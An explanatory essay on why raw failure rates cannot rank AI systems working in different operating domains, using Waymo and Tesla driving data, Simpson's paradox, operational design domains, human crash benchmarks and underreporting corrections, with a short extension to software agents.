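# Comparing the safety and competence of AI systems that operate in different domains

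## Why raw failure rates cannot rank systems that work in different conditions

People who compare the safety or competence of two AI systems usually start by dividing each system's failures by the amount of work it did. The result might be crashes per million miles for a driving system, or failed tasks per thousand attempts for a software agent, a program that carries out computer tasks with little human direction. This method is sound when both systems did the same kind of work, but they rarely do. For example, one company runs its cars on mapped streets in certain cities, while another sells a driving feature that owners can switch on almost anywhere. Part of the difference between their crash rates comes from these different driving conditions, and we can't tell how much from the rates alone.

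A system's *operating domain* is the set of conditions in which people actually use it, including places, times, weather, users and tasks. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for an event such as a crash to happen. For cars it is usually measured in miles, but it can also be measured in trips, hours or tasks. The *crude rate* is the number of events divided by exposure, with no adjustment for conditions. A *stratum* is one slice of the conditions, such as city streets at night, within which one can compare two systems' rates on more equal terms.

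Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reviewed the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counted the crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would report them to police: 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Nobody can rank the three companies from those counts because only Waymo published its driverless miles, so Zoox's lower count might reflect a careful system or a small fleet.

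A car's crash rate per mile can depend as much on where it drives as on who or what is driving. Waymo publishes estimates of how often human drivers crash in the areas it serves, for comparison with its own cars. Excluding freeways, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. Suppose two taxi firms employ only drivers who match the local average, but the first does 90 percent of its miles in Phoenix and the rest in San Francisco, while the second does the reverse. The first would have about 2.4 injury crashes per million miles and the second about 6.2, even though their drivers were equally skilled in each city. The roads may not account for the whole gap between the cities, since Waymo acknowledges that the share of crashes drivers never report may vary by place. The rates for crashes in which an airbag deploys are much closer, at 1.32 in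 Phoenix and 1.93 in San Francisco.

### Levels of automation and design domains

Driving has a standard vocabulary for what a system does and where it does it. SAE International's engineering standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the system does all the driving, everywhere).

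At Level 2 the system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must watch the road and step in when the system gets something wrong. The driver has to do this because a Level 2 system can recognize and respond to only some of the events it will meet. Level 2 products are therefore supervised driving systems, and their crash record belongs to a person and a machine working together. At Level 4 the system does the whole driving task within set conditions. If a part breaks or the conditions turn unsuitable, it brings the car to a safe stop by itself, and nobody on board needs to react. The standard's name for a system that does the whole task, at Level 3 or above, is an automated driving system, or ADS. (A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over when it asks. Cars with such systems are very rare, according to IIHS, and Level 5 cars do not yet exist.)

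A system's *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which its maker designs it to function. An ODD can be very narrow. Examples in the standard include a vehicle meant only for a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour, and a truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution center 30 miles away, by day and along one prescribed route.

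A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, but its failure rate is measured in its operating domain, the conditions in which people actually use it. A freeway feature designed for a whole country may be used almost entirely on a few commuter routes. Some systems may also be used outside their ODD. Makers design Level 3 and 4 systems to prevent this, but under the standard, Level 2 features do not necessarily do so, so a driver may be able to switch one on where it was never meant to work.

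SAE International's levels of driving automation describe how the work is split between person and machine, not how hard the conditions are. SAE explicitly rejects reading them as grades that make a Level 4 system better than a Level 2 system. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because physical barriers keep nearly everything unexpected away from them. A Level 3 system that has to cope with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather must meet much greater technical demands. The manufacturer also assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, rather than on a test. Levels therefore can't show which of two systems working in different conditions is better, and neither can raw failure rates.

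Driving systems can operate in very different conditions. Alphabet's Waymo runs a Level 4 taxi service with nobody at the wheel, inside fixed boundaries, and had opened it in 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Tesla sells a feature called FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, which owners can use on any type of roadway, but only under active supervision (Tesla support page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*). It remains a Level 2 system, and the person behind the wheel is responsible throughout (TechSpot, *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*). The name makes this easy to forget. A recent Tesla advertisement featured a 93-year-old driver who, according to the company's fine print, must still watch the road (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors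 safer*).

Tesla's Robotaxi is a taxi service that operates within digitally set boundaries, mostly in Texas and Florida. It also runs in the San Francisco Bay Area, where human drivers supervise the cars because of California's rules (Kothari, *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*). When Tesla announced in December 2026 that the service had passed 10 million autonomous miles, it did not make clear whether the total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). Without separate mileage for supervised and unsupervised driving, that total can't be used to calculate a failure rate for either.

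Software agents differ in a similar way. A *narrow agent* does one kind of task, such as processing refunds, so its developer knows roughly which cases it will have to handle. A *general agent* does many kinds of tasks, from booking travel to repairing code, and its users choose them. If the general agent fails more often, it may be worse at everything, or people may be giving it harder tasks.

### How a ranking can reverse

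Comparisons based on raw failure rates can be badly misleading. In an invented example, systems A and B have each driven 100 million miles, A mostly in cities and B mostly on highways.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 10 million | 90 million |
| Highway crashes | 10 | 135 |
| **Highway crashes per million miles** | **1.0** | **1.5** |
| City miles | 90 million | 10 million |
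| City crashes | 270 | 40 |
| **City crashes per million miles** | **3.0** | **4.0** |
| All miles | 100 million | 100 million |
| All crashes | 280 | 175 |
| **Crude rate per million miles** | **2.8** | **1.75** |

A crashes less often than B on both highways and city roads, the only roads in the example, yet B looks much safer when the results are combined. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group can disappear or reverse when the groups are pooled. It is named after Edward Simpson, who described it in a 1951 paper.

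Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic. A crude rate is a weighted average of the rates in the strata, and the weights are the shares of exposure that fall in each:

crude rate = (highway share × highway rate) + (city share × city rate)

For A this is 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.8, and for B it is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.75. A has the higher overall rate even though it crashes less often than B on each kind of road. This happens because both systems crash roughly three times as often in cities as on highways, and A does nine tenths of its driving in cities while B does only one tenth. Statisticians call the type of road a *confounder* because it is related both to the risk of a crash and to which system is driving.

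The reversal happens only because cities are more dangerous than highways and the two systems drive different mixes of roads. If they drove the same mix, whatever it was, A would have the lower crude rate. The reversal can also occur with less lopsided mixes than those in the table. With A's driving unchanged, B's crude rate falls below A's once B drives more than 48 percent of its miles on highways.

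The crude rate of 1.75 correctly measures how many crashes per mile B's fleet was involved in on the roads it drove, but it doesn't show that B drives better. The rates within each stratum may also mislead, because "city" is a broad category. If A's city miles were mostly on quiet avenues by day while B's were downtown at night, the city rates would still compare driving in different conditions. Waymo notes that streets within one city are "not equally challenging", and crash rates are generally higher late at night than by day.

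### Who picks the conditions

If the two systems drove on randomly assigned roads, as patients in a clinical trial receive randomly assigned treatments, their mixes of roads would tend to match and their raw failure rates would be a fair guide. In practice, the operator usually picks the roads. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about California's records of disengagements, the occasions in road tests when the automation stops driving or a human takes over. Developers choose their own vehicles, routes and environments, so a disengagement rate reflects both the system and the test conditions. The paper, a position piece that estimates no rates of its own, concludes that the domain is part of any claim about performance and extends the concern to medical systems, robotics and autonomous agents.

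An operator can therefore lower its crude rate by improving the system or by giving it easier work. Suppose System A's operator wants to reduce its crude rate from 2.8 to 2.0. With the present mix of roads, it must cut the crash rate in cities by about 30 percent, which could take years of engineering. It can also reach 2.0 without changing the software, by moving miles from the city to the highway until the split is half and half. An outsider who sees only the crude rate cannot tell which happened.

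Companies have many reasons to restrict a system's operational design domain (ODD), most of them legitimate. Keeping a system out of conditions it cannot handle is good safety practice, but the limits do not always reflect what the system can do. According to a footnote in the SAE International standard, revenue potential and risk management may also shape an ODD. Kothari attributes the concentration of Tesla's Robotaxis in Texas and Florida to lighter regulation there. With a supervised system, the customer makes much of the choice, deciding on each trip whether to switch the feature on, and can switch it off by tapping the brake. If drivers take over when the road looks difficult, the system's miles become easier than the driver's own, even if nobody at the company planned it.

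A system's domain can also change over time, so its failure rate this year may not be comparable with its rate last year. In October 2026, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). It also planned to grow from about 4,000 vehicles to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). If the new streets are harder than the old ones, Waymo's raw failure rate could rise even as its software improves. Tesla now aims to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its Robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). The same car would then drive unsupervised in a few districts and supervised everywhere else, and a single crash rate would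 blend the two.

To account for these differences, an evaluator has to work in order. The first step is to describe each system's domain and state the question precisely. The evaluator then counts the same kinds of event for both systems and chooses a measure of exposure that suits the question, before adjusting the rates for differences in conditions. The next step is to account for human supervisors and for cases that a system hands over or refuses, since both can make its record look better than it should. The last step is to judge whether there is enough evidence to support a ranking, and whether the result applies to places or tasks the systems have not yet met. The same steps apply to narrow and general software agents, with exposure measured in tasks instead of miles, though much less data exists for agents.

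## Describing each system's domain and stating the question

A description of an operating domain starts with a list of attributes, which are the features of the roads, weather, traffic and so on that could make a system's task easier or harder. Standards bodies have drawn up such lists for makers who must specify an operational design domain (ODD), and the same headings can be used to record where people actually use a system.

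### The attributes of a driving domain

SAE International's standard defines an operational design domain using an open-ended list of conditions, including environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. California's legal definition, which Waymo (2026) quoted in a January filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission, similarly lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and "other domain constraints".

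The international standard ISO 34503 (2023) and an earlier British specification, PAS 1883 (2020), go into more detail. Both sort the attributes into three groups:

- Scenery covers the type of road, its lanes and surface, junctions, tunnels, rail crossings, school zones, and temporary features such as roadworks.
- Environmental conditions include wind, rain, snow, fog, dust and light, as well as the quality of communications and satellite positioning.
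- Dynamic elements are the amount and kind of traffic, the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances, and the speed of the automated vehicle itself.

OpenODD, from the automotive standards body ASAM, is a machine-readable format for describing an operational design domain (ODD). A simulator could use such a description to check automatically whether a test scenario falls inside the ODD.

The finer headings can matter a lot. Waymo's filing describes its California ODD by road type, speed, weather, time of day and area, and does not mention road construction. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, mainly because they kept driving into active construction zones. One car had also tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. An evaluator who used only the filing's headings would have had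 no stratum for either situation.

However, an attribute is useful in a comparison only if someone recorded it for both the crashes and the miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas and years. It left out freeways, which the driverless cars did not use during the study period. It could not match the two groups by time of day or type of vehicle without extra assumptions, because the federal mileage figures for human drivers are not broken down by either.

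The categories must also mean the same thing for both systems. Tesla uses "arterial" for through roads where traffic flows much as it does on a highway, whereas Waymo's human benchmarks group nearly all non-freeway roads together as "surface streets". To compare the two, an evaluator would have to merge Tesla's finer categories.

### Design, permission and use

People often confuse three descriptions of a system's domain: the conditions its developer designed it for, the conditions it is allowed to operate in on a given date, and the conditions it operates in most.

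Waymo's stated operational design domain for California covers freeways, city streets, rural roads and parking lots, at all speed limits and hours, in any rain or fog. The only weather exclusion is for driverless operation when there is widespread snow or ice on the road. But Waymo also reserves the right to add restrictions at any time, such as limits on driving at certain hours or around certain road features.

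The conditions in which Waymo's cars operate have changed several times in 2026. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company halted freeway rides in May over its handling of construction zones and resumed them later in the year. After the DMV banned its cars from California freeways on November 11, Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in every market that had them, including those outside California, but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) includes the company's statement. Twelve days later, Waymo paused its whole Bay Area service because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). The ODD included rain and freeways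 throughout these changes, so a domain description needs dates that match the period in which the crashes happened.

A published service map is not always reliable either. In *Tesla's rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly 'fake'*, Lambert (2026) reports that the creator of an independent tracker found downtown spots on Tesla's map that Robotaxi would not serve. The app also quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip.

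A system may drive very few of its miles in some of the conditions it is allowed to operate in. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence supporting its application for European approval, gives the mix of road types for FSD (Supervised) on cars with its Hardware 4 computer. In North America in 2025, these cars drove about 1.9 billion miles with the feature on, 63 percent of them on highways and 4 percent on local access roads such as residential streets. For Teslas driven manually with active safety features, the shares were 46 and 11 percent. The highway share of FSD miles also fell from 73 percent in early 2024 to 62 percent in late 2025. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of the situation, any of which could affect when drivers switch the feature on.

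Place names can mislead in the same way. Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, compared with under five in Nashville, previously the coldest city Waymo served (The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*). A comparison would need the number of miles Waymo drives on snow-covered roads, which can't be inferred from the fact that it serves Denver.

The table describes the three driving services as of early December 2026.

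| | Waymo | FSD (Supervised) | Tesla Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The system | The system, with the car's driver supervising | The system, but with a supervising human driver in the Bay Area |
| Places | 15 US metropolitan areas by Potter's count | The US, Canada, Mexico, Puerto Rico, China, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand, according to Tesla | Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston, San Antonio, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and the Bay Area, according to Kothari |
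| Freeways | In the California ODD, but commercial rides suspended everywhere since November 11 | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Weather | In California, all rain and fog but no widespread snow or ice; service pauses for some storms | The driver decides | Not confirmed |
| Hours | In California, all | The driver decides | Not confirmed |
| Published exposure | Driverless miles by city | Miles by type of road | One total, with the supervised share unclear |

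Counts of Waymo's service areas differ. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) gives 13, of which five had freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. When an evaluator can't confirm an entry, as with Robotaxi's freeways, weather and hours, it is better to leave it open than to guess, because a wrong guess could lead to comparing the systems on roads that one of them never uses.

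### Domains for other kinds of AI

Aviation regulators have borrowed the idea of an ODD. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats a component's ODD as a set of operating parameters and the range of each. For a camera system that finds runways, these might be distance, height, viewing angle and visibility. The guidance also covers how the parameters depend on one another. This is useful for road vehicles too, since a system might cope with heavy rain or darkness alone but not both together.

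For a software agent, the type of task takes the place of the type of road. The other main attributes are:

- the tools the agent can use, such as a web browser or a payment system
- its permissions, meaning what it may read, change, send or spend
- its users, and anyone else whose messages or files reach it, including people trying to mislead it
- the state of its inputs, such as unfamiliar languages, badly scanned documents or websites that fail to load.

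The distinction between design, permission and use also applies to agents. Suppose a company designs an agent to handle any refund, allows it to pay out up to $100 without approval, and finds that nine out of ten requests concern late parcels. A failure rate from that agent's records mostly measures how often it fails on small refunds for late parcels.

### Four questions a comparison can answer

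Once the domains are on paper, the evaluator has to decide what to ask. "Which system is safer?" could mean any of these:

1. How well does each system do in its own domain?
2. Which does better in the conditions where both work?
3. Which would do better on a stated mix of conditions?
4. Would deploying one of them reduce total harm?

Most published driving studies measure how a system performs in its own domain, usually by comparing it with human drivers there. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless cars had a police-reportable crash rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. They state that this result applies only to the driverless vehicles they studied. A similar figure for a rival system in other cities would not by itself show which system drives better.

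Someone choosing between two taxis on the same street needs to know which does better where both work. Two systems' *overlap* is the set of conditions in which both have real exposure, and it can be small. Waymo and Tesla Robotaxi both serve Austin, Dallas, Miami, Orlando, San Antonio and Tampa, but the safety analysis that Waymo published in September 2026 covers only Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Since Tesla's Bay Area cars have supervising drivers, Austin is the only city where that analysis could be compared with a driverless Tesla record. Even there, the two services have different boundaries and may be busy at different hours.

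A regulator or insurer may care about a particular mix of driving, such as that of the whole country. The expected failure rate on a mix is a weighted average, like the crude rate:

R = Σ w_c × r_c

where w_c is the share of exposure in condition c, r_c is the system's failure rate in that condition, and Σ means adding up over all the conditions. A crude rate uses the system's own shares, but to compare two systems on a stated mix, the evaluator uses the same shares for both. Later steps of the method cover how to estimate the rates and adjust for differences within each condition.

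The formula needs a rate for every condition in the mix. Suppose the invented systems A and B from the earlier example are to work on a mix of 50 percent city, 40 percent highway and 10 percent snow-covered roads. A has never driven on snow, while B has, let us say, 5.0 crashes per million miles there. With their earlier rates for cities and highways:

R for A = 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (A's rate on snow) = 1.9 + 0.1 × (A's rate on snow)

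R for B = 0.5 × 4.0 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 3.1

A has no crashes and no miles on snow, so its crash rate there is undefined. Zero crashes in ten million miles on snow would instead be good evidence of a low rate. A would be the better system on this mix if its rate on snow were below 12 crashes per million miles, and the worse one if it were above 12. A's driving data cannot show which is true. An engineer may have good reasons to expect a rate well under 12, but the answer would then depend on a prediction about a new domain.

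The one exception is that an evaluator can sometimes show that A is worse without data on how it drives on snow. A's rate on snow can't be negative, so A's total can't be lower than 1.9. If B's total were 1.7, B would be better on this mix however well A drove on snow. An evaluator can never show that a system with missing data is better, because a crash rate per mile has no fixed upper limit. For software agents, the share of tasks that fail can't exceed 100 percent, so the evaluator can sometimes show either that such a system is better or that it is worse.

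The evaluator can also drop the missing condition and compare the systems on the rest of the mix, as long as the conclusion is explicitly limited to the conditions the systems share.

The gap is large for Waymo and FSD (Supervised). If an evaluator used FSD's 2025 mix for both, 63 percent of the weight would fall on highways, but the human comparison Waymo described in its January filing covers only surface streets.

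Whether deploying a system reduces total harm depends on its failure rate, how much it is used, and what it replaces. Suppose a robotaxi service drives 100 million miles in a year with 2 injury crashes per million miles, half the rate of local human drivers. It has 200 injury crashes. If every mile replaces a mile of human driving, those drivers would have had 400, so the service prevents 200. But if only 45 million miles do so, and the rest are driven empty or on trips that people would have made by train or not at all, human drivers would have had only 180 crashes, so the service adds 20. To break even, it must replace at least 50 million miles of human driving, assuming the train trips would have been harmless.

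Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 270 million miles than human drivers would have had. This estimates the reduction in total harm only if each mile replaced one driven by an average local driver. Teoh and colleagues point out that Waymo's driverless cars often travel with nobody aboard. Human taxi drivers also drive without passengers between fares, but people driving their own cars don't make such trips, so the reduction depends partly on how Waymo's customers would otherwise have traveled.

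### Which human driver to compare with

Many comparisons of driving systems use human drivers as the benchmark, and the result can change considerably depending on which drivers are used. The three main options are the average driver, a sober and attentive driver, and the driver of a new car.

The argument for using the average driver as the benchmark is that the average reflects the people on the road now. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, say a benchmark should represent the existing fleet fairly within the system's ODD. They used 2022 crash and mileage data for passenger vehicles on surface streets in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. They work for Waymo, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation. The average driver is a natural choice for questions about total harm, although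 a service that mostly carries people home from bars may replace drivers who are worse than average.

Goodall (2021) argues in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* that the average human crash rate is too low a standard. The average includes drunk and distracted driving, so a system that only matches it would crash less often than a drunk driver but more often than a sober one. People would not accept that from a professional taxi or bus driver.

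To find a stricter benchmark, Goodall used a US study that recorded over 3,500 drivers for three years with cameras and sensors in their cars. Because it sampled ordinary driving as well as crashes, it shows how common each kind of behavior was. Goodall calculated that "model" driving, meaning sober, rested, attentive and cautious, made up about 18.7 percent of driving but only 12.3 percent of crashes. Model driving therefore had about two-thirds the average crash rate, with 13.5 crashes per million miles instead of 20.2.

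Inattention accounted for nearly all of that difference. Excluding only drunk driving lowered the rate from 20.2 to 20.1, while excluding only inattentive driving lowered it to 13.5. These rates include very minor bumps, and alcohol is a much larger factor in deadly crashes, so a benchmark for deaths could be quite different. People can do even better than model driving. With a child in the rear seat, the rate was 6.7, about half as high.

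The main weakness of the attentive driver as a benchmark is that little local data exists. Police records capture distraction poorly and omit trips that ended safely. An evaluator could estimate the attentive driver's crash rate as two-thirds of a city's average, but this assumes that the national ratio holds in that city and for the type of crash in question. On that assumption, the Waymo crash rate that Teoh and colleagues found, 32 percent of the average, would still be about half the attentive driver's.

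Deciding how much better than the benchmark a system should be is a separate matter and requires a value judgment. Goodall describes a survey of 499 residents of Tianjin, China, in which half found 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles acceptable for human-driven cars but wanted 0.028 for automated ones. Respondents had been told that human drivers cause far fewer deaths than US figures show, which may have influenced their answers.

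The third candidate, the driver of a new car, helps separate the quality of the driving from that of the vehicle. Tesla compares FSD (Supervised) with people driving two groups of Teslas. One group consists mainly of early Model S and Model X cars without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and the other has those features. On local access roads, FSD's rate of major collisions was 71 percent below that of the older cars, but 40 percent below that of the cars with active safety features. Tesla argues that the older cars are more typical of those on North American roads, where the average vehicle is 12.6 years old. That is reasonable if the question is what happens when new Teslas replace old cars. But someone who already owns a new Tesla and is deciding whether to switch FSD on will have the safety features either way, so the 40 percent figure is the relevant one, before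 any adjustment for the conditions in which drivers use FSD.

The same issue affects comparisons with the average driver. Waymo's vehicles are much newer than the typical car, which may account for part of its advantage. The best human benchmark depends on the decision being made, and an evaluator should choose it before seeing which one makes the system look best. If two benchmarks seem reasonable, it is worth reporting the result for each.

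### Writing the comparison down as a contract

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators set out all these choices in an "evaluation contract", which states what must hold before operational data can support a claim. To write one, evaluators start with the claim and work out what evidence it would need. Lin and colleagues think evaluators too often start with whatever data exist and then look for something to conclude. The contract is meant to guard against four mismatches between evidence and claim, shown here with an invented contract for comparing Waymo and Tesla Robotaxi.

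| Mismatch | What the contract should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Construct: the events counted do not represent the ability claimed | The ability, and why these events measure it | Safe driving, measured by police-reportable crashes |
| Exposure: the opportunity for events is undefined or differs | The measure of exposure | Miles with no human in the driver's seat |
| Domain: the evidence comes from other conditions than the claim covers | The conditions, places and dates | Surface streets inside both services' Austin boundaries, over the same six months |
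| Capture and governance: recording practices differ, or an interested party controls the evidence | How events enter the data, who holds the data, and who chose the comparator | Federal crash reports, classified by outside researchers, with mileage from both companies |

An evaluator who writes this down will see, before calculating anything, that the comparison needs Tesla's driverless mileage for Austin. Tesla publishes its total mileage without a breakdown, as Kothari notes, so the evaluator would have to get the Austin figure from Tesla or give up the comparison.

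The proposal is conceptual, and Lin and colleagues have not tested whether contracts lead to better evaluations. They also note that the company operating a system usually has both the best data about it and the strongest interest in the result, a problem that a contract can expose but not remove. They recommend keeping operators involved but requiring openness about data and methods, with outside audits and replication where possible. They also recommend deciding what to record before a system goes into service, because exposure that nobody logged may be impossible to reconstruct later.

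## Counting the same events for both systems

After stating the question, an evaluator has to decide which events count as failures and then count them the same way for both systems. This is difficult for driving because robotaxi companies and private motorists report crashes under different rules. The companies have to tell the federal government about scrapes that most drivers would never report to anyone.

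*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covers Waymo's first 7.1 million miles without a human driver. The table uses the paper's figures for San Francisco, where the cars drove 1.76 million of those miles. Rates are per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Human crashes counted | Number for Waymo | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio |
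|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All federal reports | Police-reported, whole US | 29 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| All federal reports | Local, with an estimate of unreported crashes | 29 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 1.57 |
| Excluding impacts that changed speeds by under 1 mph | Local, with an estimate of unreported crashes | 14 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 0.76 |
| Police-reported | Local, police-reported | 3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 0.29 |
| Any reported injury | Local injury crashes, with an estimate of unreported ones | 1 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 0.10 |

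The cars and miles are the same in every row, but Waymo's crash rate ranges from four times the human rate to a tenth of it. The top row compares every contact Waymo had to report with only the human crashes that police recorded. Kusano and colleagues argue that Cummings made this mistake in a 2024 paper, which reported that Waymo's cars crashed four times as often as people. Kusano and colleagues all work for Waymo, but the data are public. The bottom row is based on a single crash, so its 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of ratios compatible with the data, is wide, from 0.001 to 0.62.

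The comparison also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. When two cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Waymo notes that US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. An average fleet would look more than 70 percent worse than human drivers if it were compared with 1.9. Police data also don't count a legally parked car as a crashed vehicle, so the 29 crashes in the table leave out five in which Waymo's car was parked.

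### The ladder of crash outcomes

Crash outcomes can be roughly ranked by severity, from any contact to death. The categories overlap, since a crash can injure someone without setting off an airbag. The table gives approximate counts for 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | How well human and company data match | Waymo crashes | Expected from average local drivers |
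|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact or damage | Poorly, because drivers report few minor crashes | – | – |
| Police-reported | Moderately, if both sides' reports come from the same places | – | – |
| Any injury | Moderately, because police never hear of many minor injuries | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | Well, because it either happened or it didn't | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | Well, if police judge severity for both | 3 | 58 |
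| Death | Best, because deaths rarely go unrecorded | 3 or fewer | – |

More severe crashes are easier to compare across systems, but there are fewer of them. *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, reports that police recorded about 6.1 million crashes that year. About 1.7 million of them injured someone, and fewer than 38,000 killed someone. The human drivers in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, average drivers would have had about one in the 50 million miles the study covers for Waymo, so Waymo's having none is very little evidence that its rate is lower.

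An evaluator can't assume that a system's record on minor crashes predicts its record on deadly ones. Serious crashes often happen in different ways, and a system could be good at avoiding one kind and poor at avoiding the other. It is better to report crash rates at several levels of severity and see whether they agree. Waymo's crash rate is 82 percent below its human benchmark for both injuries and airbag deployments, and 95 percent below for serious injuries. If a definition favored Waymo at one level, a different problem would have to explain its lower rates at the others.

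Even a clear event like an airbag deployment needs a careful definition. Waymo had 0.29 crashes per million miles in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, but only 0.05 in which one deployed in its own car. The human benchmarks are 1.61 and 1.06, respectively. Using the same definition for both, Waymo's rate is 82 percent lower for airbags in any vehicle and 95 percent lower for airbags in its own car. Comparing Waymo's 0.29 with the human 1.06 mixes the two definitions and gives a reduction of only 73 percent.

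Insurance claims are another kind of event to count. A third-party liability claim seeks compensation from whoever was responsible for damage or injury, so paid claims roughly reflect who was at fault as well as who was involved. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for the overall driving population. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent relative to drivers of the newest cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re conducted the study jointly, and claims data are much harder for outsiders to obtain than police records.

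### Crashes that human drivers never report

In a 2023 report, NHTSA estimated that 60 percent of property-damage crashes and 32 percent of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo uses the second figure to correct its human benchmark for injury crashes. If police hear about only 68 percent of them, the true number is the recorded number divided by 0.68:

corrected rate = recorded rate ÷ (1 − 0.32)

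A "32 percent correction" therefore raises the human rate by about 47 percent. Without it, Waymo's 82 percent reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks because no estimate exists for airbag crashes, so any underreporting there makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The main problem with the 32 percent figure is that it is a national estimate applied to particular cities. California's records contain far fewer property-damage crashes for each injury crash than Arizona's or the nation's, which suggests that reporting varies a good deal by state. The figure also combines police records, insurance data and a telephone survey, so it has no straightforward confidence interval.

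For minor crashes, the correction for underreporting can be larger than the recorded count. If drivers fail to report 60 percent of property-damage crashes, the evaluator must multiply the recorded number by 2.5. Waymo's website also quotes 69.7 percent, which implies a factor of 3.3. An estimate based on cameras and sensors in people's cars was 84 percent, which implies a factor of more than 6. The human crash rate therefore depends mostly on which estimate the evaluator uses. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their own results for crashes with any damage inconclusive.

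### Judging which crashes a person would report

Teoh and colleagues instead left the police data on human drivers unchanged and cut the company reports down to the crashes that an ordinary person would have reported. The company reports came from NHTSA's database under its Standing General Order (SGO), which has required companies to report crashes involving driving automation since 2021. The database held 1,692 records for Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024.

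Many of these were duplicates, because companies filed several updates on the same crash, and General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported each Cruise crash. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers then dropped about a quarter of these because they happened off public roads, occurred while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, as when a parking gate's arm came down on a car. Two more had narratives too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

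The three authors coded the narratives by asking whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. This question accounts for both the legal threshold for reporting and people's habit of ignoring it. They accepted a code when two of the three agreed, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They answered "yes" for 80 incidents and "maybe" for 79, so 22 percent were possibly reportable. The share was 83 percent for head-on crashes and 7 percent for crashes while backing up.

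Of those 159 incidents, 64 involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. The comparison with local human drivers was:

| | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involvements | 64 | 901,525 |
| Miles | about 50 million | about 222 billion |
| Crash involvements per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, with a confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40. This is the 68 percent reduction mentioned earlier.

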